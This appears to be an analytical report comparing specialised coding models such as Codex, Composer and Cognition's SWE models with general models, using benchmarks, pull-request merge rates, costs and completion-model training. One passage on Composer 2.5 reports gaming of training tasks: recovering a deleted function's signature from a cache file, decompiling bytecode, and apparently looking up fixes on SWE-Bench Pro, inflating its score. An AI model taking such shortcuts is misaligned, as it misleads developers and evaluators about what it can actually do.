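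OpenAI was also moving its customers to a chat interface. Later in 2023 it announced that it would focus on that interface and had no plans to release new models through the older one. Codex used the older interface, which continued whatever text it was given. Developers in the forum thread pointed out that chat models had no insert mode for filling gaps in existing code. One had prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, which fitted into Codex's context window of about 8,000 but not into GPT-3.5 Turbo's 4,096. Another had spent a long time working out which prompts worked with Codex, and the same prompts failed with ChatGPT.

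So a general model could be better at writing a function and still be a poor replacement in a particular product. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman soon announced that researchers could keep using Codex. That also mattered for the scientific record, because nobody could download and run the model independently, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) pointed out.

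### GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5

OpenAI made codex-1, the first of its new specialised models, from its reasoning model o3 and released it in May 2025. GPT-5-Codex, released that September, had extra training on tasks such as building projects, debugging and reviewing code.

The largest published difference between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 is in refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding*, GPT-5-Codex succeeded on 51.3% of OpenAI's refactoring tasks and GPT-5 on 33.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes the tasks as coming from large, established repositories in languages including Python, Go and OCaml. One task is to pass a variable called `ctx` through Gitea, a program for hosting code. The human version changed 232 files and 3,541 lines.

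A refactor like this needs little invention, but the agent has to find every place that needs the change, keep track of what it has done over hours of work and run the tests until they pass. Training on long tasks plausibly helps with this more than better general training does. But OpenAI designed the evaluation and had trained GPT-5-Codex on large refactors, so the 17 points are good evidence that specialised training helps with the tasks it targets, and weaker evidence that it helps with programming in general.

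GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 may have performed equally well on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of mostly small bug fixes. GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5% and GPT-5 had scored 74.9% a month earlier, but OpenAI had run GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks because the others did not work on its systems. On all 500, GPT-5 would have scored between 71.5%, if it failed every missing task, and 76.1%, if it solved them all, so either model could have been slightly ahead.

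GPT-5-Codex also varied its effort more than GPT-5. OpenAI compared its own employees' use of the two models and sorted their requests by how much text the model generated, including hidden reasoning. Among the shortest tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. Among the longest tenth, it spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. The employees may have given the two models different work, which would distort the figures, but a difference this large would make the specialised model feel much faster on quick edits, whatever the two models scored on benchmarks.

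OpenAI advised customers to use GPT-5-Codex only for agentic coding in Codex or a similar environment, but gave no such advice about GPT-5. A developer using GPT-5-Codex was therefore supposed to switch models to discuss a design in an ordinary chat.

### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex, released that December, as a version of GPT-5.2 trained further for agentic coding. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, it published coding scores for all three models at the highest reasoning effort. The table below adds GPT-5.4, a general model from March 2026.

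| Test | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.2-Codex (specialised) | GPT-5.3-Codex (specialised) | GPT-5.4 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming jobs | 74.6% | 76.0% | 81.4% | – |
| GDPval, office work | 70.9% | – | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| Financial models in spreadsheets | 68.4% | – | 79.3% | 87.3% |
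| BrowseComp, finding obscure facts online | 65.8% | – | 77.3% | 82.7% |

Comparing the first two columns is the closest OpenAI's published results come to isolating the effect of specialisation, and the gains are small: 0.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, 1.8 on Terminal-Bench (fewer than two tasks) and 1.4 on SWE-Lancer. In the same results, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 67.4% on a set of cybersecurity contests and GPT-5.2 scored 67.7%, although OpenAI had advertised the specialised model as having significantly stronger cybersecurity skills.

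These tests may have missed some of the benefit of GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had worked on very long sessions, large migrations and programming on Windows, which SWE-Bench Pro does not measure well. A team planning a large migration could have got more from the model than the table shows. There was little reason to prefer it for ordinary changes.

GPT-5.3-Codex then gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench over its specialised predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, but less than half a point on SWE-Bench Pro. Specialisation alone does not explain its 15-point lead over GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench, because GPT-5.2-Codex was also specialised and had almost none of that lead. GPT-5.3-Codex also improved by 11 points on financial spreadsheets and by 11.5 on web research, neither of which is programming. Something broader had changed, perhaps the base model or the way OpenAI trained it to use tools, but OpenAI has not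 published enough detail to tell.

GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points above GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench, keeping about 85% of GPT-5.3-Codex's gain. It trailed GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.2 points, which is well within the noise, and was nominally ahead on SWE-Bench Pro. Using a simulation based on how its models behave in service, OpenAI also estimated that GPT-5.4 would finish those tasks sooner at every level of reasoning effort.

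Meanwhile, GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2 on GDPval. In this test, models produce real work products, such as a sales presentation or a hospital schedule, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the model's version matches or beats a professional's. GPT-5.4 ran at a slightly higher reasoning effort, which could account for part of the gain. On a test of financial research, however, it scored 56.0%, below GPT-5.2's 59.5%.

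A general model can therefore match a specialised one at programming while being better at other work. These scores don't show whether the merger itself helped or hurt its programming, because GPT-5.4 also had new training in operating computers, choosing between tools and making documents, on top of whatever it took from GPT-5.3-Codex. A clean test would start with two copies of one base model, give only one of them the additional non-coding training, and compare their programming afterwards. OpenAI may have done this privately.

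GPT-5.3-Codex remained just ahead of GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, as heise's *GPT-5.4* correctly reported. Willison (2026) wrote on the day of the release that GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all the relevant benchmarks. That is true of the short table at the top of OpenAI's announcement, but the table leaves out Terminal-Bench, which appears in the full results further down.

### Why OpenAI merged the two lines

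OpenAI's main argument was that programming involves a lot of work besides writing code. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it gave deploying and monitoring software, writing requirements, editing text and analysing data as examples. An agent that works alone for hours has to do several of these in one session, and it cannot easily hand over to another model halfway through. OpenAI had already called GPT-5.3-Codex a step towards a single general-purpose agent. The merger a month later continued in that direction and also simplified the choice of model in Codex.

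Romain Huet, who runs OpenAI's work with developers, said in April 2026 that there had been no separate coding line since GPT-5.4. Willison (2026) quotes him confirming there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex. Huet also said that GPT-5.5 needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same tasks in Codex, but The Decoder calculated that it would still cost about 20% more to use (*OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*). A customer with simple work and a tight budget might reasonably have preferred a smaller, coding-only model.

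By September 2026, OpenAI was presenting GPT-6 Astra, a general model, as the best model for software engineering to date. InfoQ (2026) reports that it scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It has no specialised version, so outsiders can no longer estimate how additional code training would affect OpenAI's best models.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Researchers can compare coding agents on real repositories because GitHub publicly shows whether a project merged an agent's pull request. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests by five agents from December 2024 to July 2025. They included only closed requests that somebody other than the creator had commented on, from repositories that at least 100 users had starred, or bookmarked.

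| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merged during the 11 weeks when all five were active |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 68.0% |

In most cases, the kind of task made more difference than the agent. Projects merged 84.0% of pull requests for routine chores and 82.1% for documentation, but 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. When Pinna and colleagues compared agents on the same kind of task, only 6 of 64 differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of these were in bug fixes, where Codex had the highest merge rate, 83.0%, and Devin the lowest, 45.6%. Codex also beat Copilot on bug fixes, by a margin the researchers class as small. Claude Code had the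 highest rate for documentation, 92.3%, but that was 12 of only 13 pull requests.

Other researchers reached different rankings. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex again came first and Copilot last, but Copilot's rate was only 45%. The 23-point difference between the two estimates for Copilot is larger than any gap between two products in the table above. Much of it probably comes from the choice of pull requests, since including abandoned or still-open requests lowers the rate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts Claude first and estimates the odds of a merge for Codex at 1.9 times those for Copilot. If projects merged 68% of Copilot's requests, that ratio would correspond to 80% for Codex, close to what Pinna and colleagues found.

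Codex thus came out ahead of Copilot in all three studies, but this doesn't show that specialised models are better. In those months Codex ran on codex-1, a specialised model, while GitHub had chosen Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, for Copilot's new agent. Claude Code also ran on Anthropic's general models, yet its merge rate in the task-level study was 66%, 21 points above Copilot's, a gap too large for the model alone to explain.

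A more mundane explanation is that the two products opened pull requests at different stages. Copilot's agent opened a draft as soon as somebody assigned it an issue, so its failures became public. A Codex user normally looked at the finished change first and opened a pull request only if it seemed worth keeping. This alone would give Codex a higher merge rate even if both products used the same model. Copilot's pull requests also averaged 4.94 reviews, compared with 1.39 for Codex, which could mean that they needed more correction or that stricter projects used Copilot. Pinna and colleagues warn that they did not control for differences between repositories, and that projects sometimes merge code with bugs.

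### The same models in different tools

The best-known measurements of speed compare working with AI to working without it, so they do not help to choose a model. Pinna and colleagues cite one experiment in which Copilot users finished 55.8% faster and another in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the tool. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot worked on one task with Copilot and another of the same type with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The tasks included bug fixes and new features in real repositories such as the plotting library matplotlib, and agents had failed to solve the original versions on their own. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Copilot's chat offered that model and several others of similar ability, all of them general models.

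Participants completed 60% of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot, and they spent about half as much of their own time when using OpenHands. If each person attempted one task per tool, that is 12 tasks with OpenHands and 5 with Copilot. OpenHands could set up a project, run the code and fix its own errors, while the spring 2025 version of Copilot left most of that to the programmer. None of the participants had used a coding agent before, which should have favoured Copilot.

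The study is small, and three of its four authors worked for All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands. Copilot has since added its own agent, so the result no longer describes the two products. Still, the 35-point difference is far larger than any between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2, and it came from changing what the software allowed a model to do.

Much smaller software changes can also affect scores. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer from screenshots, OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, then 74.0% for the same model after adding an option to send screenshots at their original resolution. A comparison made before that change would have underrated the model by about nine points because of image resolution rather than training.

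A team can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tool by running two models in each of two tools. If the specialised model does better in both tools, its training is probably the reason. If the same tool does better with either model, it makes sense to choose the tool first. Both Codex and Copilot let users change the model, so the experiment needs only enough tasks and someone to judge the results.

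## Coding models trained from a general model

Cursor and Cognition build their coding models from publicly downloadable models from other companies. They report scores for both the starting and finished models, so the two can be compared. However, each company ran most of the tests itself, and some of the starting models had already had a lot of coding training.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

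Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor considered three downloadable models as a base and chose Kimi K2.5, a general model from Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, but it uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so running it takes much less computation than its size suggests.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor tested how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code, reconstructed a file after many edits, and answered questions about programming. Cursor based the questions on cases where an earlier Composer had needed to read a library's source code or search the web.

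The next stage was continued pretraining on mostly code. Most of the computing went into sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase used sequences of 256,000 tokens so the model could handle long sessions. A brief final phase used examples of coding tasks. The loss on Cursor's own codebase fell by roughly the same amount each time the training doubled.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better agent, so Cursor tested the connection in a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three copies a small, a medium and a large amount of continued pretraining, then gave them all the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After equal numbers of steps, the copies with lower loss on code earned higher rewards. Three copies of a model that already specialised in code are weak evidence, and they don't show how much of Composer 2's improvement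 came from continued pretraining.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model worked on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Cursor ran a copy of its production service for this, so the model had the same tools it would have with customers: it could read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web. When a session outgrew the context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final reward also applied to the summary, so training discouraged summaries that left out something important.

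The model attempted each task several times, and training compared the attempts with one another. If two of four attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other two fail and earn 0, the successes are 0.5 above the group's average, and training makes the steps in them more likely. If all four succeed and two are slightly tidier, the difference from the average might be 0.01. Some similar methods divide these differences by their standard deviation, but Cursor left out that step, which would have given tidiness in the second group as much weight as correctness in the first.

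Besides correctness, Cursor rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised bad habits such as making a to-do list and not finishing it. It also watched for new habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them. At one point, for example, the model started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

A length penalty encouraged the model to finish easy jobs quickly. Cursor took a weighted total x of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and based the penalty on

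C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)],

where k and q set how sharply the curve bends. With k = 1 and q = ½, for example, the first 3 units of effort cost as much as the next 5, or the 7 after that. A wasted step on a one-line fix therefore costs far more than a wasted step in a job with hundreds of tool calls. The model learned to save time by making several tool calls at once.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more consistent without enabling it to solve anything new. In Cursor's run, however, both the average attempt and the best of several attempts improved. Rush suggests in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the model was learning new ways to solve problems as well as favouring ones it already knew.

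### What Composer 2 and 2.5 gained

Composer 2 scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on all three benchmarks in the technical report, but the size of the gain depends on which Kimi K2.5 score is used.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own score | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | – | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |
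| Terminal-Bench | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Much of the improvement on these bug fixes may have come from skill with Cursor's tools, which is useful to people who work in Cursor but isn't evidence of better programming. The gain on Terminal-Bench looks more general, because Composer 2 scored 11 points higher than even Moonshot's figure.

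The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, which is also the benchmark closest to the training. Cursor later added tasks on planning, code review and understanding a codebase in version 3.1. On that version, Composer 2 scored 52.2% and its base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 31.9%, a smaller but still large lead of 20 points. Moonshot's later Kimi K2.6 scored 47.6%, so Moonshot closed about three quarters of that gap through ordinary updates to the base model.

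Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 and scored 63.2% on the same version, twice Kimi K2.5's score. Cursor had started again from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and trained it for much longer. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) reports Cursor's estimate that its own training accounts for about 85% of the computing that went into the model.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two new methods. One addresses the difficulty of telling which step was wrong when a session of several hundred steps receives a single reward. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and recorded how the reminder changed the model's probabilities. Cursor then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the reminder.

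The other was to create 25 times as many practice tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Composer 2.5 sometimes took shortcuts, once recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and another time decompiling Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface.

Because of this habit, Composer 2.5's gain on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents probably overstates how much better the model had become at programming. It scored 62, up from 48 for Composer 2. Nearly all of the improvement came from one of the index's three tests, a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro, where the score rose from 12% to 47%. The other two scores rose by 2 and 3 points. When Composer 2.5 couldn't look up the fixes, it lost about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

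### Cognition's SWE models

Cognition has published similar pairs of scores for three models. Each cell in the table gives the starting model's score first and the specialised model's second.

| Starting model → specialised model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code → SWE-1.7 | 30.1% → 42.3% | 72.7% → 81.5% | – | – |
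| Kimi K3 → SWE-2 | 44.2% → 50.0% | 88.3% → 92.8% | 17.7% → 23.9% | 21.5% → 27.3% |
| Inkling-Small → SWE-2 Flash | 21.5% → 45.5% | 64.7% → 89.2% | 3.2% → 24.0% | 0.9% → 20.0% |

The gains were smaller where the starting model was stronger. SWE-2 Flash gained about 24 points on each of the two older benchmarks, while SWE-2 gained about 5. SWE-2 started from Kimi K3, which had already been trained on coding tasks, so Cognition's training had less to add. SWE-1.7 started from a model that Moonshot had specialised for code, but it still gained 12 points on FrontierCode. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, take this as evidence against a limit on what further training can add.

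Cognition made SWE-2 from Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning alone. The reward for an attempt was

R = S − λC,

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ is the weight on cost. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, another dollar of work would pay off only if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Cognition used a different λ for each reasoning-effort setting and trained them all in one run. Users had complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much on simple tasks. On FrontierCode 1.1, it made its first real edit after a median of 48 steps, compared with 18 for SWE-2 at medium effort.

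Each of SWE-2's gains over Kimi K3 is weak evidence on its own. The 4.5-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 4 tasks out of 89, and the 5.8-point gain on version 4.0 is about 4 out of 66. But SWE-2 also gained 4.5 points on DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark, and gains on every benchmark are harder to attribute to luck.

Part of SWE-2's 5.8-point gain over Kimi K3 on FrontierCode may come from a difference in harness. Kimi K3 ran in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores. SWE-2 may have run in Cognition's own Devin, which Epoch AI lists among the harnesses used for the benchmark.

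Cognition built SWE-2 Flash from Inkling-Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as SWE-2. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that Cognition first trained it further on a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, blogs, code and other text. Cognition compared mixtures of data by how quickly each one lowered the loss on a separate set of code. The mixture it chose contained a lot besides code, so the other text apparently helped the model predict code, or at least didn't hinder it. The reinforcement learning that followed also included tasks meant to build general reasoning. The increase from 3.2% to 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0 is therefore a good measure of how much further training can improve a small model, but not of how much coding practice alone can.

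### How well the gains carry over

SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, close to the 50.9% scored by the general model Claude Fable 5.1, but only 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. SWE-2 seems to have learned little beyond what FrontierCode tests.

Kimi K3's scores suggest a different explanation, that most of SWE-2's weakness on the harder benchmark came from its base model. SWE-2 scores 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on both benchmarks, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over. But Kimi K3 trails Fable 5.1 by 6.7 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 34.3 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the extra training closed most of the first gap and about a sixth of the second.

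Results on FrontierCode 2.0 fit this explanation. SWE-2's score fell by 26 points between versions 1.1 and 2.0 and Kimi K3's fell by nearly 27, so SWE-2's lead grew slightly. Among general models, Cognition reports falls of 23 points for Muse Wonder and 21 for Gemini 4 Argon, but only about 10 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The strongest models' scores fell much less than those of the rest, which include both code and general models.

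Other results suggest that specialised models look best on their own makers' benchmarks. On CursorBench 3.1, Cursor's Composer 2.5 was within about a point of the highest scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On Cognition's FrontierCode 1.1, it scored 25.6%, while GPT-5.5 scored 43.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 46.5%. Cognition's SWE-1.7 was only 2 points behind Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 but 31 points behind on DeepSWE. Pan and colleagues write that Cognition applied its principles of good software engineering first in FrontierCode and then in training SWE-1.7. Training a model to meet a sensible standard isn't cheating, but it makes a benchmark based on that standard a poor guide to the model's other abilities.

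Composer 2.5 also lost its lead over the general model Claude Sonnet 5 on Cursor's own benchmark. On CursorBench 3.1, it beat Sonnet 5 at every effort setting. Version 4.0 added longer jobs, such as investigating a problem or following a design. On that version, Cursor reports 27.7% for Composer 2.5, compared with 28.0% for Sonnet 5 at medium effort and a maximum of 34.1% for Sonnet 5. Both models ran in the harness that Composer 2.5 had trained in. However, Sonnet 5 at medium effort used more than twice as many tokens, so Composer 2.5 may have been able to do the long jobs but stopped too early.

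The two newest benchmarks show what each kind of training seems to favour.

| Model | Kind | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2.1 | Specialised | 41.3% | 50.0% (version 4.1) |
| Kimi K3.1 | General | 19.9% | 59.7% (version 4.1) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 47.3% | 65.8% (version 4.1) |
| SWE-2 Flash | Specialised | 24.0% | 20.0% (version 4.0) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | General | 14.2% | 41.8% (version 4.0) |

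SWE-2.1 scored twice as high as Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode 2.0 and about 10 points lower on Terminal-Bench. SWE-2 Flash also scored higher than GLM 5.3 Flash, a general model of similar size, on FrontierCode 2.0 and lower on Terminal-Bench.

A plausible reason is that the tasks differ in how much they spell out. One Terminal-Bench task is to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing graphs. The instructions specify the interface, what to leave out and the required speed, 5,000 times that of the original. The difficulty is finding a way to do it. FrontierCode tasks leave more for the model to infer from the surrounding code, so practice on realistic coding requests should help more with them. Opus 5.5 did better than SWE-2.1 on both benchmarks, so a strong enough general model doesn't need to sacrifice one kind of task for the other.

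SWE-2.1 is Cognition's best coding model so far and also its least specialised. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) attributes much of the improvement in coding to work on "general intelligence" and long tasks, in areas from science to cybersecurity. SWE-2.1 scored 17 points higher than SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0 and 26 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.1, and Cognition trained both models from Kimi K3. However, SWE-2.1 also trained for much longer with a more stable method, so Cognition can't tell from these scores how much the broader tasks contributed. Nor is SWE-2.1 a clean comparison with Kimi K3.1, which is newer than the model it was trained from.

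### Cost, speed and fit to one tool

The best argument for specialised models in mid-2026 was their price. Cursor publishes the average cost of a task on CursorBench. The last column below is an estimate of the cost per solved task, assuming the score is a pass rate.

| Benchmark and model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CursorBench 3.1, July 2026** | | | |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | $0.87 |
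| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 64.3% | $4.37 | $6.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 63.8% | $7.59 | $11.90 |
| **CursorBench 4.0, November 2026** | | | |
| Composer 2.5 | 27.7% | $0.68 | $2.45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 36.9% | $0.17 | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 56.0% | $3.97 | $7.09 |

In July, Composer 2.5 did about as well as the two general models for an eighth or less of the price. Independent testing by Artificial Analysis in May found an even larger price difference. Composer 2.5 cost $0.07 per task, compared with $4.10 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $4.82 for GPT-5.5, both of which scored 3 or 4 points higher. A team with thousands of routine tasks could reasonably have accepted the lower score.

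By November, the advantage over small general models had gone. Haiku 5.5 scored 9 points higher than Composer 2.5 at a quarter of the cost per task. Haiku 5.5 is newer, so this isn't a fair test of specialisation, but the comparison still matters to buyers choosing between the two. SWE-2 Flash, which is also new, scored lower than Haiku 5.5 on both FrontierCode 2.0 (24.0% against 27.7%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (20.0% against 39.2%).

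Cognition's larger models compete with more expensive general ones. Cognition reported that SWE-2 scored almost the same as Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 and cost 64% less. SWE-2 Flash then matched SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0 at a fifth of the price.

Some of these savings come from pricing, not training. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 have the same number of parameters, so a token should cost about the same to produce with either. Composer 2 generated 50% more tokens than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench 3.1, yet it cost $0.56 per task, compared with $0.87 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor sets Composer's price and may accept a smaller margin on it.

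The advertised price of Composer 2.5, $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, can also be misleading because Cursor defaults to a faster version at six times those rates. Artificial Analysis found that the faster version took 6.7 minutes and cost $0.44 per task, compared with 9.3 minutes and $0.07 for the standard version. Users who don't need the answer quickly can save money by switching to the standard version.

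Companies that control a model can also choose the hardware it runs on. Cognition runs SWE-1.7 on Cerebras chips at 1,000 tokens a second, and offers a version of SWE-2.1 on them at ten times the normal speed. A general model would also run faster on those chips, so the advantage comes from the service rather than from specialised training. Faster generation also doesn't guarantee that a task finishes sooner. At medium effort, Opus 4.7 took 5.8 minutes per task and GPT-5.5 took 6.2, both slightly less than the fast version of Composer 2.5.

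The other argument for specialisation is that it can fit a model closely to its harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that Cursor needed only a model that could solve developers' problems quickly and cheaply, not a generalist. Composer 2's gain of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness is probably an example of this benefit. But Composer 2.5 is available only in Cursor, so a team that changes tools also has to change models.

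### Cursor's move to a general model

Cursor itself decided to build a general model. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had the computing resources it needed, Cursor said a lack of computing power had held back its training. Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5 partly to get a strong model without paying to train one from scratch.

The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor's next model would not be built on a downloadable one, would be about as large as the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and would handle more than coding. SpaceX had bought Cursor by then. That model is probably Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together and released in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the company's first model for more than software engineering. Unlike Composer 2.5, a coding specialist, it was also trained on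 research papers, science and engineering problems and other office work.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that SpaceXAI was presenting Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot. It was trained as a general model, although programmers are among its main customers.

Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 more broadly than Composer 2.5 and used a larger base model. On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% at $6.01 per task, compared with Composer 2.5's 27.7% at $0.68. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* also reports scores of 19.6% on a benchmark of legal work, compared with 6.7% for Fable 5.1, and 56.7% on one of clinical reasoning, compared with 62.1% for Fable 5.1. Because Grok 4.7 is also larger and newer than Composer 2.5, its lead in coding doesn't show that the broader training helped.

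When Cursor released Grok 4.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, it kept the smaller Composer 2.5 on sale at less than half those prices and promised new models of that smaller size. It didn't say whether the new models would also be coding specialists.

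## Choosing a model for completion, code search, review and explanation

Programmers also use language models for narrower jobs than those they give agents, such as finishing a line, finding a function, checking a change for security holes or working out what a program should do. Specialised models have a clear advantage in completion and a smaller one in code search. Evidence on the other jobs is limited, and much of it comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer released in 2023 and 2024.

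### Completion while typing

A completion is only useful if it arrives before the programmer types something else. JetBrains, which makes editors such as PyCharm, wanted its online completion service to answer 90% of requests within half a second. Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) report in *Mellum* that a request typically takes 400 milliseconds, and 700 at the busiest times of day. A large general model that reasons before it answers can't respond that quickly.

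The model also has to insert text between existing lines without disturbing them, which is what fill-in-the-middle training teaches. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, reports that newer chat models write good code from a description but are worse at inserting it. They put code in the wrong place, repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it. In one completion error GitHub describes, a model continued `dat` as `dataet` instead of `dataset`. A likely reason is that `dataset` is usually a single token, which the cursor had split.

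GitHub had the same trouble with next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that predicts the programmer's next change, including changes to existing code. Small general models were fast but made poor suggestions, and large ones were accurate but too slow. GitHub therefore trained its own model. The first version, trained on pull requests, did worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests contain only finished changes, so the model tended not to change half-written code and often suggested nothing. Training on recordings of volunteers at work in their editors produced the first model that beat the general ones. Evidently the training data had to show code being edited, and adding more code was not enough.

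JetBrains also moved from other companies' general models to its own in 2024, when it introduced Mellum, a small model for completion, in its assistant. ADTmag's *JetBrains Launches Proprietary AI Model to Enhance Developer Tools* (2024) reports that the delay fell to a third and that programmers accepted about 40% of the suggestions. The new version may have differed in other ways, and JetBrains gave no acceptance rate for the old one. By January 2026 the acceptance rate for its online completions was about 30%, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026). The suggestions did not necessarily get worse, because JetBrains had added languages since 2024 and may have calculated the rate differently.

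Acceptance rates are easy to misread because they can rise without programmers accepting more suggestions. In September 2025 Cursor announced a new version of Tab, its completion model, that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). GitHub's November 2025 model for next edits showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, which works out at about 4% fewer accepted suggestions. In both cases the main improvement was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

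Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained for this. In a simplified version of their method, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor trains its Tab completion model with a reward of 0.75 for each accepted suggestion, −0.25 for each rejected one and 0 for making none. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average of −0.15, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The method can only use suggestions made by the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again, which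 takes one and a half to two hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and few makers of general models have this kind of feedback.

GitHub found that training for acceptance alone favoured short, easy suggestions, so it now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. Its October 2025 completion model raised the number of characters kept by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and cut the delay by 35%. The previous model was also custom-made, so these gains don't measure the advantage over a general model. On a public test of filling gaps in Python functions, GitHub's model did better than a small general model from OpenAI (GitHub calls it GPT-4.1-mini in one part of its post and GPT-4o-mini in another).

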